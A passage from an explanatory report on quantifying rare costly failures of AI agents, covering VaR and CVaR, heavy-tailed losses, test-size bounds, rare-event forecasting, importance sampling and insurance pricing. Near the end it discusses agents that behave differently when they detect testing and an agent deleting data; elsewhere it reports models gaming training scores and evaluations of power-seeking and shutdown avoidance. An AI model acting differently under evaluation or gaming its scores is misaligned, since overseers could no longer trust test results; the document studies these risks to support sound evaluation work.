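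An exceedance curve gives more information than any single number. For the original B, the curve stays at 0.2% for every amount below $100,000 and then drops to zero. For the altered B, it starts at 40% and drops to zero at $500. The area under each curve is the expected loss, which is $200 in both cases. VaR is the amount at which the curve first falls to or below the tail share. Because the two curves cross, they don't show which agent is better. The buyer has to decide whether the altered B's higher chance of losing more than $100 matters more than the original's higher chance of losing more than $10,000.

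Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, tested how software performs when developers select it by different measures. They had Claude Opus 5 write rules for deciding which requests a server should accept, and compared each rule with first come, first served. Rules selected for their average result beat first come, first served by 29.8% on average, but did 9.2% worse in the worst 5% of cases. Selecting by VaR, the 95th percentile, gave a 4.1% improvement in those worst cases, and selecting by CVaR gave 6.0%. The CVaR result isn't surprising, since CVaR is the average of the worst 5%. Both tail-based selections improved the average by only 12.3%.

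### When CVaR is only a rescaled mean

The original B's CVaR at 95%, the average loss over its worst 5% of jobs, is its expected loss divided by the tail share, $200 / 0.05 = $4,000. At 99%, the same calculation gives $200 / 0.01 = $20,000. This calculation works whenever harmful jobs are rarer than the tail share, because the tail then includes every harmful job and the other jobs in it are harmless.

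Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove the general version for a system that earns a return X, with x* as the highest return possible. If the chance of getting less than x* is below s, then

CVaR(s) = (E(X) − (1 − s) × x*) / s

For an agent's losses, the best outcome is no loss, so x* is zero. If we count losses as positive numbers, the formula becomes E(L) / s. It doesn't apply to the original B at 99.9%, because B destroys a database in 0.2% of jobs, which is more than the tail share s of 0.1%. The formula would give $200,000, twice the most B can lose in a job. The correct figure is $100,000.

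A CVaR that only rescales the mean can't distinguish two agents with the same mean. Suppose another agent ruins $10,000 worth of files in 2% of jobs. Its expected loss is $200 and its 95% CVaR is $4,000, the same as B's, although B's failures are ten times as severe. The 99% CVaR does distinguish them. It is $20,000 for B and $10,000 for the other agent, because the other agent's 2% failure rate exceeds the 1% tail share.

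Bourigault and colleagues found the same effect when they compared two methods of allocating test runs to estimate the CVaR of language-model workflows. One method concentrated runs on the steps that most affected the tail, and the other on the steps that most affected the mean. On questions about financial reports, where failures were rare, the tail-focused method was clearly less accurate in 15 of 16 settings and clearly more accurate in none. On multiple-choice questions with more frequent failures and a heavy penalty for confident mistakes, it was clearly more accurate in 23 of 24 settings.

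Anyone who publishes a CVaR should also publish the frequency of harmful runs. If that frequency is below the tail share, the CVaR adds no information about severity beyond what the mean provides. A smaller tail share fixes this but leaves fewer harmful runs for estimating the average.

The right tail share varies from user to user. Liu, Wu and colleagues argue in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) that medical advice calls for more caution than casual conversation, so they trained a single model that lets its user choose the share.

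### How to calculate CVaR

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to calculate CVaR without working out VaR first:

CVaR(s) = the minimum over a of [ a + E(max(L − a, 0)) / s ]

The calculation starts with a trial cutoff, a. For each job, subtract a from the loss and count the result as zero if it is negative. Average these excesses over all jobs, divide by the tail share and add a back. Then repeat with other cutoffs and keep the smallest answer. For the original B, three trial cutoffs are enough to show the pattern:

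| Trial cutoff | Result at 99% | Result at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | **$20,000** | $200,000 |
| $50,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | **$100,000** |

The smallest result in each column is the CVaR. The cutoff that produces it is the VaR, which is $0 at 99% and $100,000 at 99.9%. With test data, the average is over the recorded jobs instead of the true distribution. The expression has no local minimums above its lowest value, so a computer can find that value easily, even while choosing among many possible designs.

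The 1999 paper assumes that losses vary smoothly, so that no single amount has a positive probability. B's losses violate this assumption because 99.8% of them are exactly zero. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the method to such cases. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that several definitions of CVaR that agree for smooth losses disagree for lumpy ones. For example, B's VaR at 95% is zero. The average loss at or above zero covers every job and is $200, while the average loss strictly above zero covers only the destroyed databases and is $100,000.

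The correct figure, $4,000, lies between them. It comes from splitting the jobs with no loss and averaging the destroyed databases with just enough of those jobs to fill the worst 5%. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, the abstract of a talk, calls this splitting the atom of probability. Liu and colleagues still use the looser definition of CVaR, the average outcome at or beyond the cutoff, which would give $200 for B, although their training method uses the Rockafellar and Uryasev formula. Readers should check which definition produced the CVaR reported for an agent that rarely fails.

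### One job and one year

A per-job measure is useful for comparing agents or deciding whether to delegate a particular job. A firm's budget has to cover a whole year, and only the expected loss converts from one to the other by multiplication. If the original B does 1,000 independent jobs a year, its losses are:

| | Per job | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $200 | $200,000 |
| 95% VaR | $0 | $500,000 |
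| 99% VaR | $0 | $600,000 |
| 95% CVaR | $4,000 | about $545,000 |
| 99% CVaR | $20,000 | about $659,000 |

VaR works much better over a year than for a single job. B destroys two databases in an average year, so the loss is no longer too rare to affect the 95% VaR. The altered B has a yearly 95% VaR of about $213,000, and the ranking, which was backwards for single jobs, is now correct.

The improvement depends on the number of jobs. A client that gives B 25 jobs a year has a 4.9% chance of losing a database that year. Because this is below 5%, its yearly 95% VaR is zero, and a client relying on VaR would set aside nothing for the loss. With 26 jobs the chance is 5.1%, and the VaR is $100,000. CVaR rises only slightly, from $100,000 to about $102,600.

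### Coherence

The jump from 25 jobs to 26 breaks a rule that many people would expect any measure of risk to follow. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four such rules and called a measure that satisfies them all coherent. Applied to an agent's losses, they are roughly these:

- If one agent never loses more than another in any circumstances, its risk is no higher.
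- The risk of two sets of jobs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Adding a certain cost of $50 to a job raises its risk by $50.

VaR breaks the second rule, called subadditivity. Each of the 26 jobs has a 95% VaR of zero, so the VaR for all of them together should be no more than zero, but it is $100,000. CVaR obeys the rule, since 26 jobs at $4,000 each add up to $104,000, slightly more than the $102,600 for all of them together. Acerbi and Tasche point out that when a measure breaks this rule, a regulator could require enough capital for each branch of a bank and still find the whole bank short.

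Subadditivity also helps when nobody knows whether failures will happen together. The 95% CVaR for 1,000 of B's jobs can't exceed 1,000 × $4,000, or $4 million, however the failures are related. It reaches that limit if a single fault has a 0.2% chance of destroying all 1,000 databases in the same year. The yearly 95% VaR would then fall from $500,000 to zero, even though the client would have a 0.2% chance of losing $100 million.

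Acerbi and Tasche go too far in saying that a measure that breaks these rules doesn't deserve to be called a measure of risk, partly because the rules don't single out one alternative. Expected loss and the largest possible loss both satisfy all four, though they lead to very different decisions. The third rule is also open to question. For a firm with $150,000 in the bank, losing $200,000 is much more than twice as bad as losing $100,000.

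### Heavy tails

B can destroy at most $100,000 per job, which makes every measure in this section finite. Some kinds of loss have no obvious upper limit, and their largest cases are so large that the average depends almost entirely on them. A common model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss is greater than x is

P(L > x) = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss and α, the tail parameter, controls how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is 2, losses ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. If α is 1, they are only ten times as rare, so losses between $10,000 and $100,000 add as much to the average as those between $1,000 and $10,000. Every further tenfold range adds the same amount again, without end, so the mean is infinite. If α is below 1, each range adds more than the one before.

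The figures below are for harmful failures that cost at least $1,000:

| α | Chance that a failure costs over $1 million | Mean with no limit | Mean with a $1 million limit | Mean with a $1 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in a million | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 1.1 | 0.05% | $11,000 | $6,000 | $8,500 |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | Infinite | $24,000 | $208,000 |

No real firm can lose an infinite amount. Chen and Wang (2024) accept this in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, but argue that models with an infinite mean often fit loss data better than models with a finite one. They also warn that imposing a limit on losses can give varying or misleading results. The last row shows why, because when α is 0.7 the mean depends mostly on the limit the analyst picked.

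An agent's access can set a real limit on the losses it causes. If a firm cuts the most an agent could destroy from $1 billion to $1 million, the average cost of a failure in the last row falls from $208,000 to $24,000, even if the agent fails just as often. Limiting access also makes the average easier to estimate, because a single loss can't dominate it as much.

Without a credible limit on the size of losses, the average from a test or a claims record can be very misleading. Every finite sample has a finite average, even if the true mean is infinite. In that case, the average doesn't settle as more losses arrive. One claim more than doubled the mean in the Wisconsin insurance data, and under a heavy-tailed model a larger claim could do it again.

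Heavy tails can also be a reason to prefer VaR to CVaR. If the mean is infinite, CVaR is infinite at every tail share, while VaR and the exceedance curve remain finite. In the last row, with no limit, the 99% VaR of a failure is about $720,000. Chen and Wang recommend methods based on the ranking of losses instead of their averages when an analyst can't rule out an infinite mean.

There are no good estimates of α for AI agents, partly because incident collections rarely record dollar losses. The closest evidence comes from related fields, and it conflicts. Chen and Wang cite studies that put α between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses and between 0.7 and 1.2 for banks' operational losses, which come from errors, fraud and system failures. Six of the eight banking estimates were below 1, but only two significantly. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found that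 cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly had infinite means.

*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion using a database of more than 200,000 complaints to the French Gendarmerie. This may be because the Gendarmerie serves rural areas and the outskirts of towns, where the people and small businesses that complain have less to lose than a multinational. If so, how heavy the tail is for agents will depend a great deal on who uses them and what those users let them access.

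### Who can rely on the average

Suppose a client runs its own copy of the original B at negligible cost and values each finished job at $400. B completes 60% of jobs, so the client gains an average of $40 per job after subtracting the damage. Should the client use B?

A risk-neutral buyer, who judges a gamble only by its average result, would choose B. This is sensible for a very large buyer. Over a million independent jobs, the expected damage is $200 million with a standard deviation of only about $4.5 million, so the expected gain of $40 million is almost certain. Such a buyer would have little reason to reject B because of its CVaR.

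A small firm with 50 jobs a year can't count on that average. Its expected gain is $2,000 a year, but in about 90% of years it gains around $12,000, and in the others it loses a database worth $100,000. If that loss would close the firm, it has a 9.5% chance of closing within a year and a 63% chance within ten, and once closed it can't earn the later gains that would have offset the loss.

This disagreement predates AI. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on. The average prize is infinite, but Chen and Wang note that few people would pay more than $20 to play. Daniel Bernoulli explained this in 1738 by proposing that people value money by its logarithm, so gaining or losing a dollar matters more the closer they are to having nothing.

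By Bernoulli's rule, whether to use B depends on the client's wealth. The average change in the logarithm of wealth W per job is

0.6 × ln(1 + 400/W) + 0.002 × ln(1 − 100,000/W)

This is positive only if W is above about $320,000. A client with $1 million should therefore use B, but a client with $150,000 shouldn't. A client with $100,000 or less should refuse however small the chance of losing the database, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. That last result is too strict, since people routinely accept tiny chances of ruin. The logarithm is also only one possible way to weigh losses, and Chen and Wang point out that another lottery can make even the average logarithm infinite. Still, the rule explains how two sensible clients can make opposite choices about the same agent from the same loss data.

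The strongest argument for averages is that small clients can pool their losses, through an insurer or an operator that reimburses them. Each client then pays something close to the average, plus the cost of the arrangement. This works well for independent losses with a limit, like B's. It fails if one fault hits everyone at once, and it can fail even for independent losses if the tail is heavy enough.

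Suppose two firms face independent Pareto losses with tail index α and agree to pay half of each other's. Each firm is now exposed to two possible large losses but pays only half of each, so a loss must be twice as large to cost the firm the same amount. Losses of that size are 2^α times as rare, so the chance of a very large bill changes by a factor of about 2^(1 − α). Pooling therefore halves that chance if α is 2 but raises it by about 23% if α is 0.7.

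*Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes a stronger result for Pareto losses with an infinite mean. Holding a share in several such risks, instead of all of one, raises the chance of losing more than any given amount, so anyone who prefers smaller losses should keep a single risk. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concludes that firms facing such losses may not share them at all. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) traces the early work on this problem to 1965. The theorems apply only to losses without an upper limit, so a firm that limits its losses by restricting what its agents can reach also makes them easier to share.

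The choice of measure then follows from the decision:

| Decision | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| A large buyer compares agents for many independent jobs | Expected yearly loss |
| A small client decides whether to use an agent | Chance per year of a loss it couldn't survive, from the exceedance curve |
| An operator sets aside money for damage | Yearly VaR for the size of the reserve, and yearly CVaR for the average loss in the worst years |
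| A developer compares two versions of an agent | Expected loss, with CVaR at a tail share below the frequency of harmful runs |
| A firm decides how much access to give an agent | Largest possible loss, especially if the tail may be heavy |

The small client's measure is the easiest to explain but needs the most evidence. A firm with 50 jobs a year needs an agent that destroys data in at most about one job in 5,000, a tenth of B's rate, to keep its chance of losing a database below 1% a year.

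## How to estimate failures too rare to appear in a test

Benchmarks with a few hundred tasks can't show that an agent destroys data in no more than one job in 5,000, the limit for a small firm with 50 jobs a year. Agent B does so in 2 of every 1,000 jobs, ten times as often, yet it has a 63% chance of finishing a 230-task test without destroying anything:

0.998²³⁰ ≈ 0.63

### What a clean test can rule out

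Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without a harmful failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 230 runs without a failure give only an upper limit of about 1.3% on the failure rate, more than six times B's actual rate. The table shows how many runs a tester needs to set a stricter limit or to measure the rate itself.

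| Failure rate | Clean runs needed to bound the rate | Runs needed if one failure occurs | Runs needed to measure the rate to within about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 500 (agent B) | 1,500 | 2,400 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 24,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 1 million |

The last column uses a standard error of 10%. Thirty thousand runs would cost about $70,000 at $2.34 each, the average in the first Remote Labor Index tests, or $4.5 million at $150 each, the top budget in the 2026 update.

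If a failure can cost at most V and the firm can accept an average loss of E per job, the rule calls for about 3V/E clean runs. For a $100,000 database and an acceptable loss of $20 per job, that is 15,000 runs. Restricting the agent to data worth $10,000 reduces the number to 1,500.

Safety tests of chatbots have the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 attempts has a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Even a perfect score on the largest test it reviews, which has 2,100 prompts, would not rule out a harm rate of one in 701.

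Tests that find no failures are also poor at comparing two versions of a model. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failure either before or after training meant to make the model's code more secure. The tester learns that both failure rates are probably below 0.15%, but not whether the training helped.

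### The billion-hour problem

Engineers ran into these limits long before there were AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for equipment on passenger aircraft. They worked out what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, the chance of a further time t without one is

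t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a failure-free period gives only even odds of another equally long one. An observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more. For an agent with 230 clean jobs, the formula gives a 19% chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean.

An observer who has good reasons for confidence before the test can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure essentially has to believe that before the test. A developer's good record doesn't justify that much confidence. If ten earlier products all met the requirement, and the observer had no opinion before the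 first, the eleventh still has a 1 in 12 chance, about 8%, of not meeting it.

Fixing failures as they appear brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so those that remain are hard to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so after a change to an agent's model or instructions, earlier runs without a failure are weaker evidence about the agent.

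In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their basic message still held, but denied having set a numerical limit that applied to every system. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests practical, which shifted the doubt to the testing equipment and the grader. For example, if a grader notices only half of an agent's harmful runs, the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 6/n. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even the safety standard IEC 61508 recognizes that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

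Researchers have since developed several ways to get more information from each run. They all replace some of the missing data with an assumption.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A clean run gives a yes-or-no answer, but the task behind it may have been close to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how close. They estimate each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behavior, and use the riskiest queries in a small test to predict the riskiest ones in a much larger deployment. Applied to an agent's tasks, the method has four steps:

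1. Estimate the failure probability p for every task in the test, either by running the task many times or by reading the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful output.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of tasks that score at least as high.
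4. Extend the line to rarer tasks, such as the riskiest in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the line is approximately straight far enough into the tail. In practice, −ln p then shrinks by the same factor each time the number of tasks grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which the factor is 0.75:

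| Riskiest task in | −ln p | Failure probability p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% | Forecast |

If the tester ran each of the 1,000 tasks once, they would probably see no failures. But according to the forecast, a deployment of a million tasks is likely to include one task that fails about once in 18 attempts. The tester can use the same line to estimate the chance of at least one failure across the whole deployment.

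Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries per substance, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results from much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

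A tenfold error in the forecast can matter a great deal to a buyer. If the forecast is one destroyed database in 5,000 jobs, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 50,000 to one in 500 (B's rate), and the expected loss could be anywhere from $2 to $200 per job.

Of these experiments, the one closest to an agent's work used multiple-choice questions to test whether each of 100,000 sets of instructions made an AI assistant more likely to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecast probabilities were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it has tools.

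The method can also require more runs than ordinary testing. In a more realistic trial, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each query. Doing that for 1,000 agent tasks would take 100,000 runs, more than three times the 30,000 failure-free runs that put an upper limit of one in 10,000 on a failure rate. They suggest abandoning low-risk queries early. The method takes much less computation when one step decides the outcome, because a tester with access to the model's probabilities could read off the chance of a delete command at that step without running the whole job.

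### Training an agent whose risk is easier to forecast

The forecast can be badly wrong if a dangerous kind of task is missing from the test. Suppose one job in 3,000 exposes an agent to an access token that lets it delete live data. A test of 1,000 jobs has a 72% chance of including no such job, in which case the line fitted to the test describes only ordinary jobs. A deployment of 100,000 jobs would include about 33 of the dangerous ones.

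In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Part of the error comes from having only a few high scores, which adds noise and usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The rest of the error depends on the model. The forecast is too low if the scores in the model's tail rise faster than a straight line, or if the test is missing a rare, risky kind of prompt.

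The shape of the tail depends on the model, so the two researchers changed the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and trained the model to reduce the forecasts' squared error.

In the first of two main experiments, a language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were especially strong attacks. In the second, a simulated agent crossed a grid to reach a goal, and 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on new tasks.

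| Method | Password game | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the forecast, leave the model alone | Less than 6 | 6 |
| Train the model to reduce risk | Less than 6 | 15 |
| Train the model to be forecastable | About 60 | 14 |
| Train to reduce risk, then correct the forecast | Less than 6 | 26 |
| Train to be forecastable, then correct the forecast | About 75 | 52 |

These are squared errors, so a 60-fold reduction makes the typical error about eight times smaller. On the grid, training for forecastability was no better than ordinary training until the researchers also corrected the forecast. However, it did cut the agent's worst shortfall on new grids by more than two-thirds.

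A model could also make its forecast more accurate by becoming more dangerous. In a trial without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main experiments therefore blocked training signals that would have raised a task's risk score. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2.

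Training a model against any score can also teach it to lower the score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first token (word or word fragment) of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from one of the larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and none of their models carried out long jobs with real tools, so nobody knows yet whether this training works for a commercial agent.

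### Making failures common, then reweighting them

Importance sampling takes a more direct approach. A tester alters the agent so that it fails often, counts the failures, and gives each one less weight to correct for the alteration. Suppose an altered version of B destroys a database in 20% of runs instead of 0.2%. In 1,000 runs it destroys about 200. If every destructive run became 100 times as likely, each counts as 1/100 of a failure, and the estimate is

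200 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.2%

The standard error is about 6% of the estimate. Testing the original B directly would take about 125,000 runs to be as accurate.

In practice, each failure needs its own weight, which is the probability that the original agent would produce that exact run divided by the probability that the altered agent would. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered agent can still fail in every way the original can. But it can be very unreliable if the alteration makes some kinds of failure common and others rarer.

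For example, suppose B causes deletions by typing the wrong folder name in 0.1% of runs and by using a token with too much access in another 0.1%. The altered agent gets the folder name wrong in 20% of runs but misuses the token in only 0.001%. About 99% of 1,000-run tests will include no misuse of the token. Their estimates will be around 0.1%, half the true rate, and nothing in their results will reveal the error. In the other 1%, a single misuse has a weight of 100 and pushes the estimate above 10%.

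*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the altered model automatically, making a chosen event more likely while penalizing large departures from the original model. The researchers tested this method on 319 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using two small language models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They chose mostly harmless events, such as a particular word appearing in the next 10 to 50 tokens, because they could calculate the true probabilities of those accurately.

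For events with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in passages of 50 tokens, importance sampling needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Direct sampling would need about 92 million. Even including the training of the altered model, importance sampling took about 950 times less compute.

The savings were much smaller for more complicated or less rare events. These results are for events in which the smaller model had to produce three particular words in order:

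| Probability of the event | Samples needed directly | Samples needed with importance sampling | Direct cost divided by full cost of importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |
| 0.01% | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 |
| 0.003% | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 0.0001% | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

In the first row, importance sampling was about 59 times as expensive as direct testing because of the training. B's failure rate of 0.2% is close to the rate in that row, so a tester might do better to test B directly with a few thousand runs. The break-even point could be very different for a commercial agent, since both its runs and its training cost far more.

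*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applied the idea to harmful text and matched most estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with only 1,000 importance samples. Yang and colleagues point out that this approach first needs examples of the harmful behavior, which are hard to get when the behavior is extremely rare. Their own method instead needs a measurable signal that makes the event more likely, such as the probability of a delete command.

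Both methods require access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial agent usually don't have. The method from Yang and colleagues estimates the probability of failure for one fixed prompt, so a tester would need to repeat it for many tasks to estimate a rate for a whole job. The tester is also deliberately producing severe failures, which Schwarzer and Niekum warn can be dangerous even during an evaluation, so the altered agent should have access only to copies of real systems.

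### Spending the budget on the steps that matter

A tester who can restart an agent in the middle of a job doesn't need to change the model. Suppose B runs into an obstacle in 1% of jobs and destroys the database in 20% of those cases, which gives its overall rate of 0.2%. If the firm already knows the 1% from its records, it can start 500 runs at the obstacle and estimate the 20% with a relative standard error of 9%. It would need about 62,000 complete jobs to estimate the overall rate with the same relative accuracy.

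This works only if the tester knows which step is dangerous. Tail-Influence Sampling, from Bourigault and colleagues, tries to find out. It estimates CVaR, the average result in the worst share of cases, for a process whose steps a tester can sample separately:

1. Sample every step a few times in a pilot test and build a rough model of the process.
2. Use that model to calculate how much the varying outcomes of each step affect the CVaR estimate. Call this influence σ.
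3. Divide most of the remaining budget in proportion to σ, and keep a small share to spread equally over all steps.
4. Calculate CVaR from the new samples.

If two steps have influences of 1 and 3, they get 25% and 75% of the budget before the equal share. In a long process, this can be much more accurate than equal allocation. In a theoretical example with ten equally common steps, only one of which affects the tail, the ideal allocation has a tenth of the mean squared error.

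CliffWalking is a standard simulation in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Bourigault and colleagues used a version with slippery ground and estimated the average return in the worst 10% of runs. With the same number of simulated moves, Tail-Influence Sampling had a 76% lower mean squared error than simulating complete runs, which cuts the typical error roughly in half. Its mean squared error was also 41% lower than that of a method that sampled each step according to how often the agent reached it.

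Tests on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, gave mixed results. A language model chose one of eight prepared answers and then reviewed its choice twice. The basic method rarely did clearly better than dividing the budget equally, because a small pilot test can miss a rare, costly outcome at one step, and the method then gives that step too few samples. The researchers therefore also tried a safer version, which averages each step's influence-based share of the budget with a share based on how often the step occurs.

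With 100 to 200 samples per step, the safer version's squared error was about a tenth of that from equal allocation for the model Qwen3-4B, and between a fifth and a third for Phi-4-mini. With larger budgets, its squared error was also 12% to 32% lower than that from complete runs for Phi-4-mini, but complete runs were better for Qwen3-4B. An allocation designed to estimate the mean usually did even better, because CVaR was only a rescaled mean here.

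Bourigault and colleagues suggest using the pilot test to compare the allocation that suits the tail with the one that suits the mean, and choosing the tail-based one if the two differ enough. This rule picked the better method, or an equally good one, in 141 of 148 settings. B's failures are much rarer than one in ten, so a tester estimating its worst 10% of jobs should use the mean-based allocation.

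These experiments sampled from stored distributions of the models' responses, so they don't show how much computation the method would need with a live agent. A real agent's situation also includes every file and message it has seen, which makes it much harder to list separate, repeatable steps. A tester could still apply the general idea by saving the agent's state at a few obvious danger points, such as a failed login or an empty query result, and running the agent many times from each one.

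### What more runs can't fix

Repeating the same tasks can add many runs but little new evidence. Suppose a tester runs 230 tasks 130 times each and sees no harmful failure. The rule of three, applied to all 29,900 runs, would seem to give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 10,000. But if 1% of all possible tasks make the agent fail every time, the test has a 10% chance of including none of them, however many times each task is repeated. The relevant sample size is then 230, which gives a bound of 1.3%.

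Failures tend to cluster in a small share of tasks. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each safety prompt three times on each model and found no failures in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs. A small group of pairs accounted for most of the failures, and several prompts produced failures all three times. A tester with a fixed budget who wants to estimate the failure rate on new work should therefore usually add tasks before repetitions.

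A test also measures failure rates only under the conditions it samples. If 2% of a client's jobs involve a live database and the agent destroys it in 10% of those, the overall failure rate is 0.2%, the same as B's. A million clean runs on jobs without a live database would not reveal this failure. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, but acknowledge that users may change what they ask as models improve. When Schwarzer and Niekum made forecasts from only the mildest password attacks, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Retraining with the same mismatch between test and deployment largely removed the problem, but required samples of the stronger attacks.

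Testers can estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear, even though they can't sample kinds they haven't thought of. The Good–Turing estimate, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains in an appendix, is the share of observations that belong to a type seen exactly once. Suppose an agent has 30 harmful failures in 1,000 runs. It overwrites files in 15, emails the wrong customer in 10, and fails in 5 other ways once each. The estimated chance that the next run will produce a new kind of failure is 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

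The uncertainty is large. The same appendix gives a general guarantee that, at 95% confidence, works out to plus or minus 16 percentage points for 1,000 runs and about half a point for a million. The guarantee covers every possible distribution, so the actual error will often be smaller. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound that remains valid when testers check results as they go and decide when to stop. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the reasoning to operating conditions that appear too rarely in a test to support a reliable conclusion.

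None of these estimates includes the cost of new kinds of failure. A firm can get a cautious figure by multiplying the probability of such a failure by the most it could lose. If 0.5% of jobs could bring a new kind of failure and the agent can reach data worth $100,000, the average loss could be as much as $500 per job.

Failure rates are hardest to estimate for an agent that behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognized the test and reduced pollution only then. If an agent is careful whenever its surroundings look artificial, 30,000 clean test runs bound its failure rate only in surroundings that look artificial. An agent could also be less careful in tests, since it may be more willing to delete data it thinks is test data, as the PocketOS agent's "confession" suggests. More runs, reweighting or extrapolation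 can't correct for these differences, because they all start from the agent's behavior in the test.

Records of real work avoid the problem, at least for the agent version and the kinds of jobs they cover. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring risk after deployment, when a rising maximum could give warning before the first failure. A firm with 50 jobs a year would need 300 years to collect 15,000 clean jobs. An operator with 1,000 such clients could collect them in under four months if it keeps the agent unchanged throughout and hears about every loss.

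## How insurers price losses caused by agents

Insurers have long learned about rare losses from the claims of many clients. They use these claims to set each client's premium, the price of the cover.

### From losses to a premium

Suppose a client gives agent B 50 jobs a year and wants insurance against destroyed databases. B destroys one worth $100,000 in 0.2% of jobs, so the client loses an average of 0.1 databases a year. The policy has a deductible, D, which is the first part of each loss and falls on the client. It also has a limit, C, which is the most the insurer will pay. For a loss of size S, the insurer pays

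min(max(S − D, 0), C)

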